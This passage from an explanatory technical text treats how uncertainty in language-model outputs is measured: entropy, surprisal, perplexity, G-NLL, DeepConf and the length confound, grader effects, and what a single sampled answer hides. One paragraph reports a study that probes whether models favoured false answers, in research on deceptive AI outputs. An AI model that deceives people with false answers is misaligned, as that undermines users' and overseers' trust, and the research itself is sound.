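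The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" give a concrete case, which *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses as an illustration. In many models the lists of numbers for these words form a parallelogram, so that "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman". If this holds exactly, the logits of "king" and "woman" always have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". Exponentiating turns the sums into products:

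p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

If only "king" and "woman" can follow some context, each half of the time, the true entropy is 1 bit. But the model cannot give both of them a high probability while giving "queen" and "man" a low one. If these four are the only tokens, the model minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 0.25, which results in an entropy of 2 bits. The extra bit comes from the geometry of the output layer, but someone reading the entropy would mistake it for uncertainty about the text.

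Errors of this kind can give probability to tokens that should have none. Finlayson and colleagues use them to explain why systems that exclude improbable tokens produce better text. They prove that if a model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ (in natural-log units), it never overestimates a token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). For δ = 0.05 the limit is 0.049, so discarding all tokens with a probability below that removes every impossible token, along with some possible ones.

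Recent results suggest that the bottleneck has little effect on the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state of only two numbers is enough, in principle, to give the top token its correct probability to any desired precision. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) derives bounds for several top tokens at once. These proofs apply to a suitably chosen output layer, so a trained layer with an exact parallelogram would still have the problem with "king" and "woman". On this evidence, the bottleneck should distort the top probability and the margin less than the full entropy, which also includes the improbable tokens.

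Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs during training. The correction computed from the loss has one component per token in the vocabulary, but it has to pass back through the output layer, which has only d dimensions. In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, they found that 95 to 99% of the correction's size was lost in this step. To measure the effect, they trained eight models of about two billion parameters that differed only in the number of these dimensions. The widest model (4,096 dimensions) reached the final loss of the narrowest (32 dimensions) about 16 times as fast.

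They also made up a language in which every text repeats one symbol, so the true entropy is zero after the first symbol. A small network can represent this language perfectly, and models with small vocabularies learned it. With 131,072 symbols, training failed at every learning rate tested, and the sampled text soon switched to other symbols. Since the next symbol was never ambiguous after the first, the network's uncertainty there came from the failure of training.

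### What several models would add

One model's probabilities cannot separate chance from ignorance, but a group of models sometimes can. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The idea is that data determine the answer where there are enough of them, so that the networks agree there and differ elsewhere. Averaging the networks' probabilities gives a combined distribution, and its entropy divides into two parts:

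entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as the standard decomposition. The models' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. In an invented example, two models both give "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half. Their averaged distribution has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each model's own, so the disagreement is zero. On the capital of Australia, one model gives "Canberra" 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.02, while the other does the reverse. The averaged distribution again has 1 bit of entropy, but each model's own has only 0.14 bits, so the disagreement is the remaining 0.86 bits.

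If both models divide their probability evenly between "William" and "Shakespeare", the decomposition treats the choice of wording exactly like the coin. The method can also miss a misconception that the training text repeats, because separately trained models will probably all learn it and agree on the wrong answer.

The main obstacle to using ensembles with large language models is the computation and memory they need. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five sets of parameters in memory and five computations for every token. In Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison of methods, mostly developed for smaller networks, full ensembles require the most resources and are also the standard of quality. Lighter versions share most of the network and duplicate only the last layer, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. These save computation, but their members are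 less diverse. Networks that share most of their parameters also share most of their errors, and disagreement can't reveal ignorance where all the members make the same error.

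## Accumulated improbability: scoring a whole answer by its probability

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a step before it picks a token, while surprisal measures how improbable the chosen token was. Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens in an answer gives its accumulated improbability, the simplest score for the answer as a whole. The calculation needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model produced, without extra samples or a second model.

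### The sum of surprisals

The chain rule gives the probability of an answer as a product of token probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ p(y | x) = −log₂ p(y₁ | x) − log₂ p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log₂ p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the surprisal of one token. In the invented example of the Scottish capital, "Edinburgh", the full stop and the end marker had probabilities of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.90. Their surprisals are 0.64, 1 and 0.15 bits, which add up (before rounding) to 1.80 bits. That is the negative logarithm of 0.288, the probability of the complete answer.

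Every token with a probability below one adds to an answer's accumulated improbability, so a long answer is improbable even if the model gave each token a fairly high probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, or 1.52 bits of accumulated improbability. Forty such tokens have a joint probability of 0.015, or 6.08 bits. A program that flagged every answer above 4 bits would flag only the longer answer, although each token in both had the same probability.

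Part of this effect is reasonable. An answer with ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. But most tokens settle spelling, grammar or the choice between equivalent wordings rather than make claims, and the probability of an answer is the probability of its exact wording. "Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" and "The capital is Edinburgh" all state the same fact, so the probability of that fact is divided among them. A longer answer usually has more alternative wordings, which leaves a smaller share for each.

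### Averages and minimums

The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens. Perplexity, described earlier as a measure of training progress, can be computed for a single answer in the same way, by raising 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/m) log₂ p(y | x)) = p(y | x)^(−1/m)

If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9 = 1.11 at any length. The table compares four invented texts.

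| Text | Probability | Accumulated improbability (bits) | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.52 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.04 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 40 tokens at 0.9 | 0.015 | 6.08 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99, 1 at 0.3 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 1.07 | 0.3 |

The last text might be a fluent sentence in which the only uncertain token is the name or date the user asked for. Its perplexity is the lowest of the four because the average includes nineteen predictable tokens. The uncertain token alone would have a perplexity of 1/0.3 = 3.33. Adding the rest of the sentence lowers the perplexity to 1.07, even though the accumulated improbability rises slightly, from 1.74 to 2.01 bits. Averaging therefore removes one effect of length but introduces another, because extra predictable words make an answer look more certain.

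The minimum-token score uses only the least probable token. Unlike the total and the average, it singles out the last text in the table. However, that token may be harmless, such as the first word of an unusual phrasing. The minimum also depends on length. If each token has a 1% chance of falling below 0.3, a 20-token text contains at least one such token 18% of the time, and a 200-token text does 87% of the time.

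A compromise is to average the probabilities of several of the least probable tokens. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a chain of thought by the mean probability of its least probable 10% of tokens, on the grounds that most of the others are generic and barely help distinguish strong reasoning from weak. Using any share between 5% and 15% gave similar results.

The plain total often does better than the average. Goloburda and colleagues tested both. On questions with one correct answer, the prediction rejection ratio (higher is better) was 0.580 for the total and 0.556 for perplexity. On questions with several correct answers, the ratios were 0.417 and 0.372. The total did better in all four of their settings, but the study found similar answer lengths across the types of question, which limits how much length could distort the total.

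### The probability of the most likely answer

Researchers long treated the probability of a single answer as a convenient baseline with little theory behind it. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that this probability is as principled a measure as entropy, provided the answer is the model's most probable one.

Their argument starts from proper scoring rules, the family of penalties that includes the Brier score. You can turn any such rule into a measure of uncertainty by having the model draw a whole answer from its own distribution, applying the penalty, and averaging over all possible draws.

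With the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the drawn answer, and the average penalty is the entropy over whole answers. Computing this entropy exactly would require the probability of every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples.

With the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 if the drawn answer is the model's most probable answer, y*, and 1 otherwise. The average penalty is the chance of drawing anything else:

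uncertainty = 1 − p(y* | x)

This quantity increases with −log p(y* | x), so both rank answers in the same order. Information theorists call −log p(y* | x) the min-entropy. It never exceeds the ordinary entropy, because entropy averages the surprisals of all possible answers and the min-entropy is the smallest of them.

Two of the invented distributions in the earlier table have a favourite with probability 1/2 and less probable alternatives. Their entropies are 2 and 5.5 bits, but both have a min-entropy of 1 bit. The zero-one score depends only on the probability of the model's favourite answer, which is arguably what matters to someone who sees only that answer.

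Finding the most probable text also takes too much computation, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Aichberger and colleagues therefore use the text that greedy decoding produces and call its accumulated improbability G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. G-NLL can overestimate the min-entropy but never underestimate it, because the greedy text cannot be more probable than the most probable text. In the earlier example, where greedy decoding found a text with probability 0.30 and missed one with 0.36, G-NLL is 1.74 bits and the min-entropy is 1.47 bits.

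Finding an answer close to the most probable one can take far fewer samples than guaranteeing an accurate entropy estimate, because only one sample has to land near the top. If the answers whose log-probability is within 0.5 of the maximum (in natural-log units) have 30% of the total probability, ten samples have over a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the entropy, the guarantee depends on the range of log-probabilities. With a range of 20 units, it takes about 2,950 samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real distributions usually need fewer samples, but it explains why an entropy estimated from ten samples can be far off.

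Greedy decoding nearly always found the most probable text in simulations small enough to check every text, with artificial vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and texts of up to four tokens. At each step, those distributions typically had two tokens that were much more probable than the rest. Ordinary answers are longer, which gives greedy decoding many more chances to pick a token that rules out the most probable text.

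The theory shows that G-NLL measures a definite quantity, but it doesn't show that this quantity is the best one to measure. Like most entropy methods, G-NLL leaves out the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Like token entropy, it also counts a choice between two wordings of the same answer as uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version based on the most probable meaning, but estimating it takes many samples, which removes the computational advantage.

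### Short answers and long ones

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. The questions came from three datasets of trivia, simple arithmetic problems and questions people typed into Google. Each model answered every question twice, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

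The rival methods drew ten samples per question, at a temperature chosen on separate questions. The best of them was a version of semantic entropy that groups the samples by meaning and counts the samples in each group. G-NLL used a single greedy answer. Its average AUROC was 0.721, against 0.707 for this version of semantic entropy, and it came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. The table breaks down the averages.

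| Score | Short answers, graded by word overlap | Short answers, graded by a model | Sentences, graded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| G-NLL divided by length | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Entropy over wordings, ten samples | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The lead is small, but G-NLL takes about a tenth as much computation, so it would be preferable even if the methods tied. Scores differ much more between the columns than between the methods. For full sentences, G-NLL ranged from 0.56 to 0.65 across the six models, not far above guessing. Dividing by length lowered the average for sentences from 0.62 to 0.55. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the few improbable tokens that matter, as in the invented example of the wrapped guess.

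Greedy decoding contributed to the result. On the trivia questions, the accumulated improbability of a randomly sampled answer was a clearly worse sign of error than that of the greedy answer. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and so often finds more probable ones, improved the result a little more.

Texts of several paragraphs are harder still. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) had models write about 50 people and 50 other topics, split the texts into single claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They computed each claim's perplexity from only the tokens that expressed it. On the five models whose probabilities they could read, perplexity's AUROC averaged 0.620 for the biographies and 0.552 for the other topics. Counting how many of five sampled texts supported the claim gave AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.726 on the same models.

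Fan and colleagues describe a case that helps explain the weakness. A model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. The later details plausibly follow from the mistaken profession, so their tokens can have high probabilities even though the claims are false.

### Confidence over stretches of reasoning

A chain of thought can have thousands of tokens, so its total improbability mostly reflects its length, and its average hides short stretches where the model was uncertain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses averages over shorter stretches to reduce the computation needed for majority voting, in which a model works through the same problem many times and the most frequent final answer wins. On the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82%, but it required 511 additional chains per problem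 and 100 million additional tokens.

The method, DeepConf, starts from a quantity called token confidence. At each step, it takes the k most probable tokens and averages their surprisals without weighting them:

C = −(1/k) [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ]

A high value means high confidence, even though token confidence is an average of surprisals. When one token is almost certain, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore very large surprisals, which dominate the average. For the four tokens in the Scottish example, the token confidence is 2.80 bits at temperature 1 and 4.54 bits at temperature 0.5, where "Edinburgh" has a probability of 0.87. The minimum for four tokens is 2 bits, when all are equally probable. Like entropy, token confidence depends only on the distribution, not on which token the model drew.

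DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of, say, 2,048 tokens. It then scores the chain by its lowest window, by the mean of the lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens, the tail. It leaves low-scoring chains out of the vote and weights the remaining votes in proportion to their chains' confidence. DeepConf can also run during generation. It uses 16 complete chains to set a threshold for the problem, then stops any new chain as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below that threshold.

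The best-known result comes from gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME problems. Accuracy was 91.8% for a single chain, 97.0% for a majority vote of 512 chains, and 99.9% for a vote among only the 10% of chains with the highest tail confidence. With early stopping, DeepConf used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than full majority voting, with equal or better accuracy.

Fu and colleagues compared this tail filter with majority voting in 14 combinations of model and test. The filter did better in 11, with gains from 0.1 to 14.3 percentage points, and worse in three. The largest gain was for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9%. On the same problems, gpt-oss-120b fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. These competitions have 30 problems each, so one problem accounts for 3.3 points. Fu and colleagues repeated each vote 64 times,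 which averages out chance differences in which chains were chosen but not in which problems were on the test.

### Chain length as a rival explanation

Wrong chains of thought tend to be longer than right ones, so a score that depends on length will detect some errors even if it measures nothing else. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (October 2026), Mallappa tested DeepConf's score for this dependence on length, using 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model generated 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school word problems from GSM8K.

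Mallappa computed the AUROC separately within each problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not raise it, and excluded chains that ran out of tokens before answering. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicted each score from the logarithm of the chain's length, then tested only the part of the score that the line did not predict.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
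|---|---|---|
| Chain length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens did as well as DeepConf's score on one test and better on the other. With the effect of length removed, DeepConf's score was no better than chance.

This happens partly because a longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window average tends to be lower by chance alone. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect, because confidence drifts slowly over hundreds of tokens and averaging leaves such drifts largely intact. If the confidence of neighbouring tokens were unrelated, averaging would shrink random variation by a factor of about 45 and almost eliminate the effect.

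Mallappa confirmed this within single MATH500 chains, where differences between right and wrong chains play no role. As the portion considered grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74. When the tokens' confidence values were shuffled, it fell by only 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same slow drifts but otherwise random values, it fell by 1.10.

The score also had little practical value in this test. Filtering the chains before the vote gave 89.0 to 92.0% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 92.0% for the full vote. With half the budget of the full vote, generating fewer chains reached 90.0%, and the best rule for stopping chains early reached 88.4%.

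These results do not refute Fu and colleagues' gains on larger models and harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong chains to compare, so the intervals are wide (0.372 to 0.607 for the MATH500 score with length removed). Many chains were also shorter than one window (44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K), so their lowest window is the average of the whole chain. A model having trouble with a problem may also be less confident and write more, so removing length can remove some real information about that trouble. Still, a token count provides that information without computing a confidence score.

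A May 2026 study reached a more favourable conclusion with the same small model. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a chain's final answer was right. Its only input was the sequence of token confidences from up to the last 2,048 tokens, without the question or the text. For each of three benchmarks, they generated 128 chains for each of 1,200 questions and tested the network on 300 questions not used in training.

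NeuralConf separated correct chains from incorrect ones better than tail confidence did at every length tested. Windows of 64 tokens were generally more informative the closer they were to the end of a chain, and the last part of a chain was more informative than a first part of the same length. The model gives its answer at the end of the chain, so some of this signal may come from its confidence in the answer tokens.

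Weighting votes by NeuralConf's scores raised accuracy only slightly, from 93.3 to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7 to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7 to 82.4% on science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The largest gain is about two questions out of 300. On ReClor, a test of logical reading, the predictions were only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but improved with a 7-billion-parameter one.

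Liu and colleagues did not compare NeuralConf with chain length. In one analysis, they used only chains of at least 2,048 tokens, so every input had the same length. The network still separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than the raw values did. This makes it less likely that NeuralConf merely detects short inputs, but the confidence pattern at the end of a chain could still be related to the chain's total length.

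Mallappa mainly tested a fixed formula, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a network to find whatever pattern was useful. With the effect of length removed, Mallappa's own trained detector, which measured how quickly confidence fluctuated, had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH500. Confidence over time may well contain some information beyond length, but the lowest window is a poor way to extract it, at least for this model.

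### How grading changes the ranking

All these comparisons depend on labelling answers as right or wrong. In the G-NLL experiments, the same method on the same short answers scored 0.83 with one grader and 0.72 with another. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of grader can change the ranking of the methods. All three G-NLL researchers also worked on this paper.

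Random grading errors do little harm to the order. If a grader flips each label with probability p, the expected AUROC becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better method still scores higher.

Systematic grading errors can reverse the ranking of accumulated improbability and perplexity. Suppose a grader counts the words that an answer shares with a short reference, and marks a correct full sentence wrong because most of its words are not in the reference. Accumulated improbability is high for long answers, so it will appear to detect these supposed errors. Perplexity, which corrects for length, will appear to detect them less well.

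Ielanskyi and colleagues measured the danger by comparing 14 methods on question-answering datasets and recording how often each ranked in the top three. They did this once with the average over several language models acting as judges, and once with whichever grader made each method look best.

| Method | Share of top-three places, several judges | Share of top-three places, most favourable grader |
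|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Minimum-token score | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.000 | 0.188 |

A researcher who tried several graders and reported the best one could make the minimum-token score look like a leading method. G-NLL would also overtake length-normalised semantic entropy. Answer length, which uses no probabilities, was among the top three almost a third of the time even with the more reliable grading, so a length baseline is needed for more than just chains of thought.

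A single judge model is not enough either, because verdicts vary with the prompt, the model chosen and chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that the resulting standard deviation of the AUROC can reach 0.04, while the difference between G-NLL and semantic entropy in the earlier test was 0.014. That test averaged over many models and datasets, which makes the difference less noisy than one from a single comparison. But the same judge graded every answer in two of the test's three columns, so any bias of that judge would remain in the average. Using four different judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little benefit.

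Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests. G-NLL did well on the longer outputs in code generation, though no method was best everywhere. Dividing the score by length hurt performance in practically every setting except the detection of damaged input.

### Improbable for other reasons

In that exceptional setting, Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled some of the words in a passage before asking a question about it. A good uncertainty score should rise with the share of words shuffled. Correcting for length improved both perplexity and semantic entropy here, the reverse of the pattern for finding wrong answers. Answer length was again a very strong signal.

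A model can also compute the surprisal of the text it reads, since it produces a next-token distribution at every position. High surprisal may mean that the input contains typing errors, an unfamiliar dialect or specialised notation. The model is then working with text unlike most of its training data, though it may still answer correctly.

Rare names have a similar effect when the context leaves the choice open. When a story introduces a new character, a common surname might be one token with a probability of 0.2, or 2.3 bits. A rare one might be four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 11.1 bits, though neither name is an error. Rarity matters much less when the context determines the name. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Burkina Faso can give "Ouagadougou" a high probability even though the word is rare.

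Surprisal also rises when a question has several correct answers. Goloburda and colleagues calculate that each of N equally probable answers has a surprisal of log₂ N bits. If a question asks for a desert animal and twenty answers are equally probable, each has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, whereas a wrong date with a probability of 0.3 has only 1.7. When questions were vague, by contrast, they found that the models seldom asked for clarification and settled on one interpretation, so their answers had less uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions.

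Text from another source tends to be improbable too, even if it is entirely correct. If a text follows a distribution q and the model's distribution is p, the average surprisal has two parts:

average surprisal = entropy of q + mismatch between q and p

The mismatch, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the earlier "tea" and "coffee" example, the model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average surprisal of 1.00 bit, of which 0.88 bits come from the variation in the text and 0.12 from the model's error. Text by someone who phrases things unusually can therefore have a higher improbability than the model's own confident mistakes.

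One remedy is to use the ratio between a text's probability under a fine-tuned model and under its base model. Whatever makes the text improbable under both, such as a rare name, largely cancels out. Aichberger and colleagues mention a method that uses this ratio to detect unfamiliar input.

### A model's perplexity and an answer's improbability

Researchers compare models by measuring their perplexity on the same text. The entropy of the text is then the same for every model, so any difference in average surprisal comes from the mismatch between a model's probabilities and the text's true distribution, and a lower value means better prediction. When researchers use improbability to judge answers, they keep the model fixed and vary the text, so a difference may come from an error, a rare word, a choice of wording or the answer's length.

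Pachocki's proposal to compare AI developers' models by perplexity relies on the first use. In this view, training a language model is training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki expects progress on this measure to explain much of the progress in AI and wants the measure to inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

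Comparing models from different companies also requires a common unit, because their tokenizers split text differently. Suppose two models give a text the same probability of 1/1024, or 10 bits in total. A model that splits the text into five tokens has a perplexity of 4, and one that splits it into ten has a perplexity of 2. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters or bytes, instead of tokens, avoids this discrepancy.

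Even with a fair comparison, a user would not know whether to trust a particular answer. Suppose one model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.6 on each of ten questions. A second model gives the correct answer 0.9 on nine of them, but on the tenth it gives 0.1 to the correct answer and 0.9 to a wrong one. The second model predicts the correct answers better overall, with a perplexity of 1.38 against 1.67. But its wrong answer to the tenth question has a perplexity of 1.11, the same as each of its nine right answers.

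## What is lost when a single output is drawn

A program with access to a model's log-probabilities can compute surprisal, entropy and the other scores, but most readers see only text. The text contains only the tokens the model drew, so someone who reads one answer doesn't know how probable it was, which other answers were possible, or how probable those were.

### One sentence from two distributions

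Suppose two models answer a question about the capital of Australia, and each gives probability only to "Canberra" and "Sydney". The first gives "Canberra" 99% and the second gives it 51% (the numbers are invented). With greedy decoding, both print "The capital of Australia is Canberra" every time, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the model gave "Canberra" 99% or 51%.

A single sampled answer is weak evidence of the probabilities that produced it. If one model splits its probability 99 to 1 between "Canberra" and another answer, and a second model splits it 51 to 49, both will usually print "Canberra" or do so slightly more often than not. A reader who thought the two splits equally likely beforehand should, after seeing "Canberra", give the 99-to-1 split a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.51) = 0.66. Even that conclusion requires knowing that only these two splits and two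 answers are possible, which chatbot users don't know. Repeated sampling can recover some of the missing information, but it takes more computation.

### Calibrated probabilities and flat assertions

Suppose a calibrated model splits its probability 70 to 30 between two answers on each of many questions. The favoured answer is right on 70% of the questions and the other answer on 30%. Greedy decoding always picks the favoured answer, so it is right 70% of the time. Sampling picks the favoured answer 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

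When a calibrated model gives one answer probability p and the only other answer a smaller probability 1 − p, greedy decoding is right with probability p and sampling is right with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Split | Greedy decoding right | Sampling right |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 50% |
| 70 to 30 | 70% | 58% |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 98% |

Sampling reduces accuracy the most, by 12.5 percentage points, when the split is 75 to 25. The loss is small at either end of the table, because near an even split both answers are about equally likely to be right, and near certainty the model rarely draws the worse one.

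With either greedy decoding or sampling, the software can print the same flat assertion, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", whether the model's split is 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. In the 70-to-30 case, a reader who takes every assertion as certain will be overconfident by 30 percentage points with greedy decoding and by 42 with sampling, even though the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. For its statements to be calibrated too, the model would have to put its uncertainty into words.

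Knowing a model's overall accuracy only partly makes up for not seeing its probabilities. If half of a model's answers come from 99-to-1 splits and half from 51-to-49 splits, all calibrated and decoded greedily, the model is right 75% of the time. A reader who assigns 75% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the nearly certain answers from those that are little better than a coin toss. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.19 for this reader and 0.13 for someone who sees the probabilities.

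The drawn answer can also contradict the one the model ranked first. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it. One record was an equipment log with seven warnings, and the question was whether it contained more than five. Shkolnikov measured the models' preference between "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer. In cases where the model preferred the true answer but the sampling settings left the false one possible, about one sampled answer in five was false. A researcher looking for deception therefore can't establish from the text alone that the model favoured a false answer.

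### The game of twenty questions

A single reply is also misleading when it seems to report an earlier choice. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a user tells a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would pick an object and keep to it, but the chatbot can generate each answer to fit the previous ones without ever settling on an object.

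If the user gives up in a game of twenty questions and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This shows that the model chose the object only when it sampled the reply, although the reply reads like a report of a choice made at the start.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, meaning that those models almost always answered "no",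 whichever number they were asked about.

A total near the correct value of 1 can be a coincidence. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a longer game, in which it answered questions about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games within 250 questions. This is weaker evidence that the model had no fixed object, because it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from faulty comparisons.

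In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked which of ten numbers a model had supposedly picked for a game. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game, even at temperature zero. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in an internal belief.

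Shkolnikov argues that the models had made no choice that could drift. If a model replies only "DONE" to an instruction to choose secretly, every run has the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state. Nothing in the model at that point distinguishes a run that later produces "3" from one that later produces "7". When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the context instead, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability and the drift practically disappeared, so the same models could keep to a choice once the text contained one. The results fit this explanation better than they fit an unstable belief.

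Shanahan and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that the chatbot could fix this by recording its object in a monologue hidden from the user. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested this with four open models. In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into copies. In one copy, they asked the model for its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other.

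The models passed in 2 to 12% of runs when they had only the visible conversation, and in 82 to 98% when the system also preserved their hidden reasoning between turns, which standard chat interfaces do not do. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. Preserving the reasoning raised pass rates on this task from 2–26% to 16–82%, but one model hardly improved, so memory was not the only difficulty.

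Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that the visible conversation is not enough for a model to answer guesses about a secret word reliably. Suppose two words fit everything so far, and the next guess is a letter that occurs in only one of them. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same whichever word is the secret, so the reply can't be reliably correct for both. The proof assumes that the secret varies between games. A model that always used the same word could be consistent without memory, but anyone who had played before would know the word.

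### How serving settings change the odds

Even a user who asks the same question many times may not see the model's own probabilities, because the software often changes them before the draw. Temperature rescales the logits. Three other common settings remove improbable tokens and rescale the rest so that they add up to one:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
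- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.

Here is their effect on the invented example of the Scottish capital.

| Setting | Edinburgh | Glasgow | Aberdeen | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
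| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Min-p with fraction 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p and min-p give the same result here, but they differ when the distribution is flat. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, top-k with k = 2 removes eight tokens that are just as probable as the two it keeps, top-p with p = 0.9 removes one, and min-p removes none.

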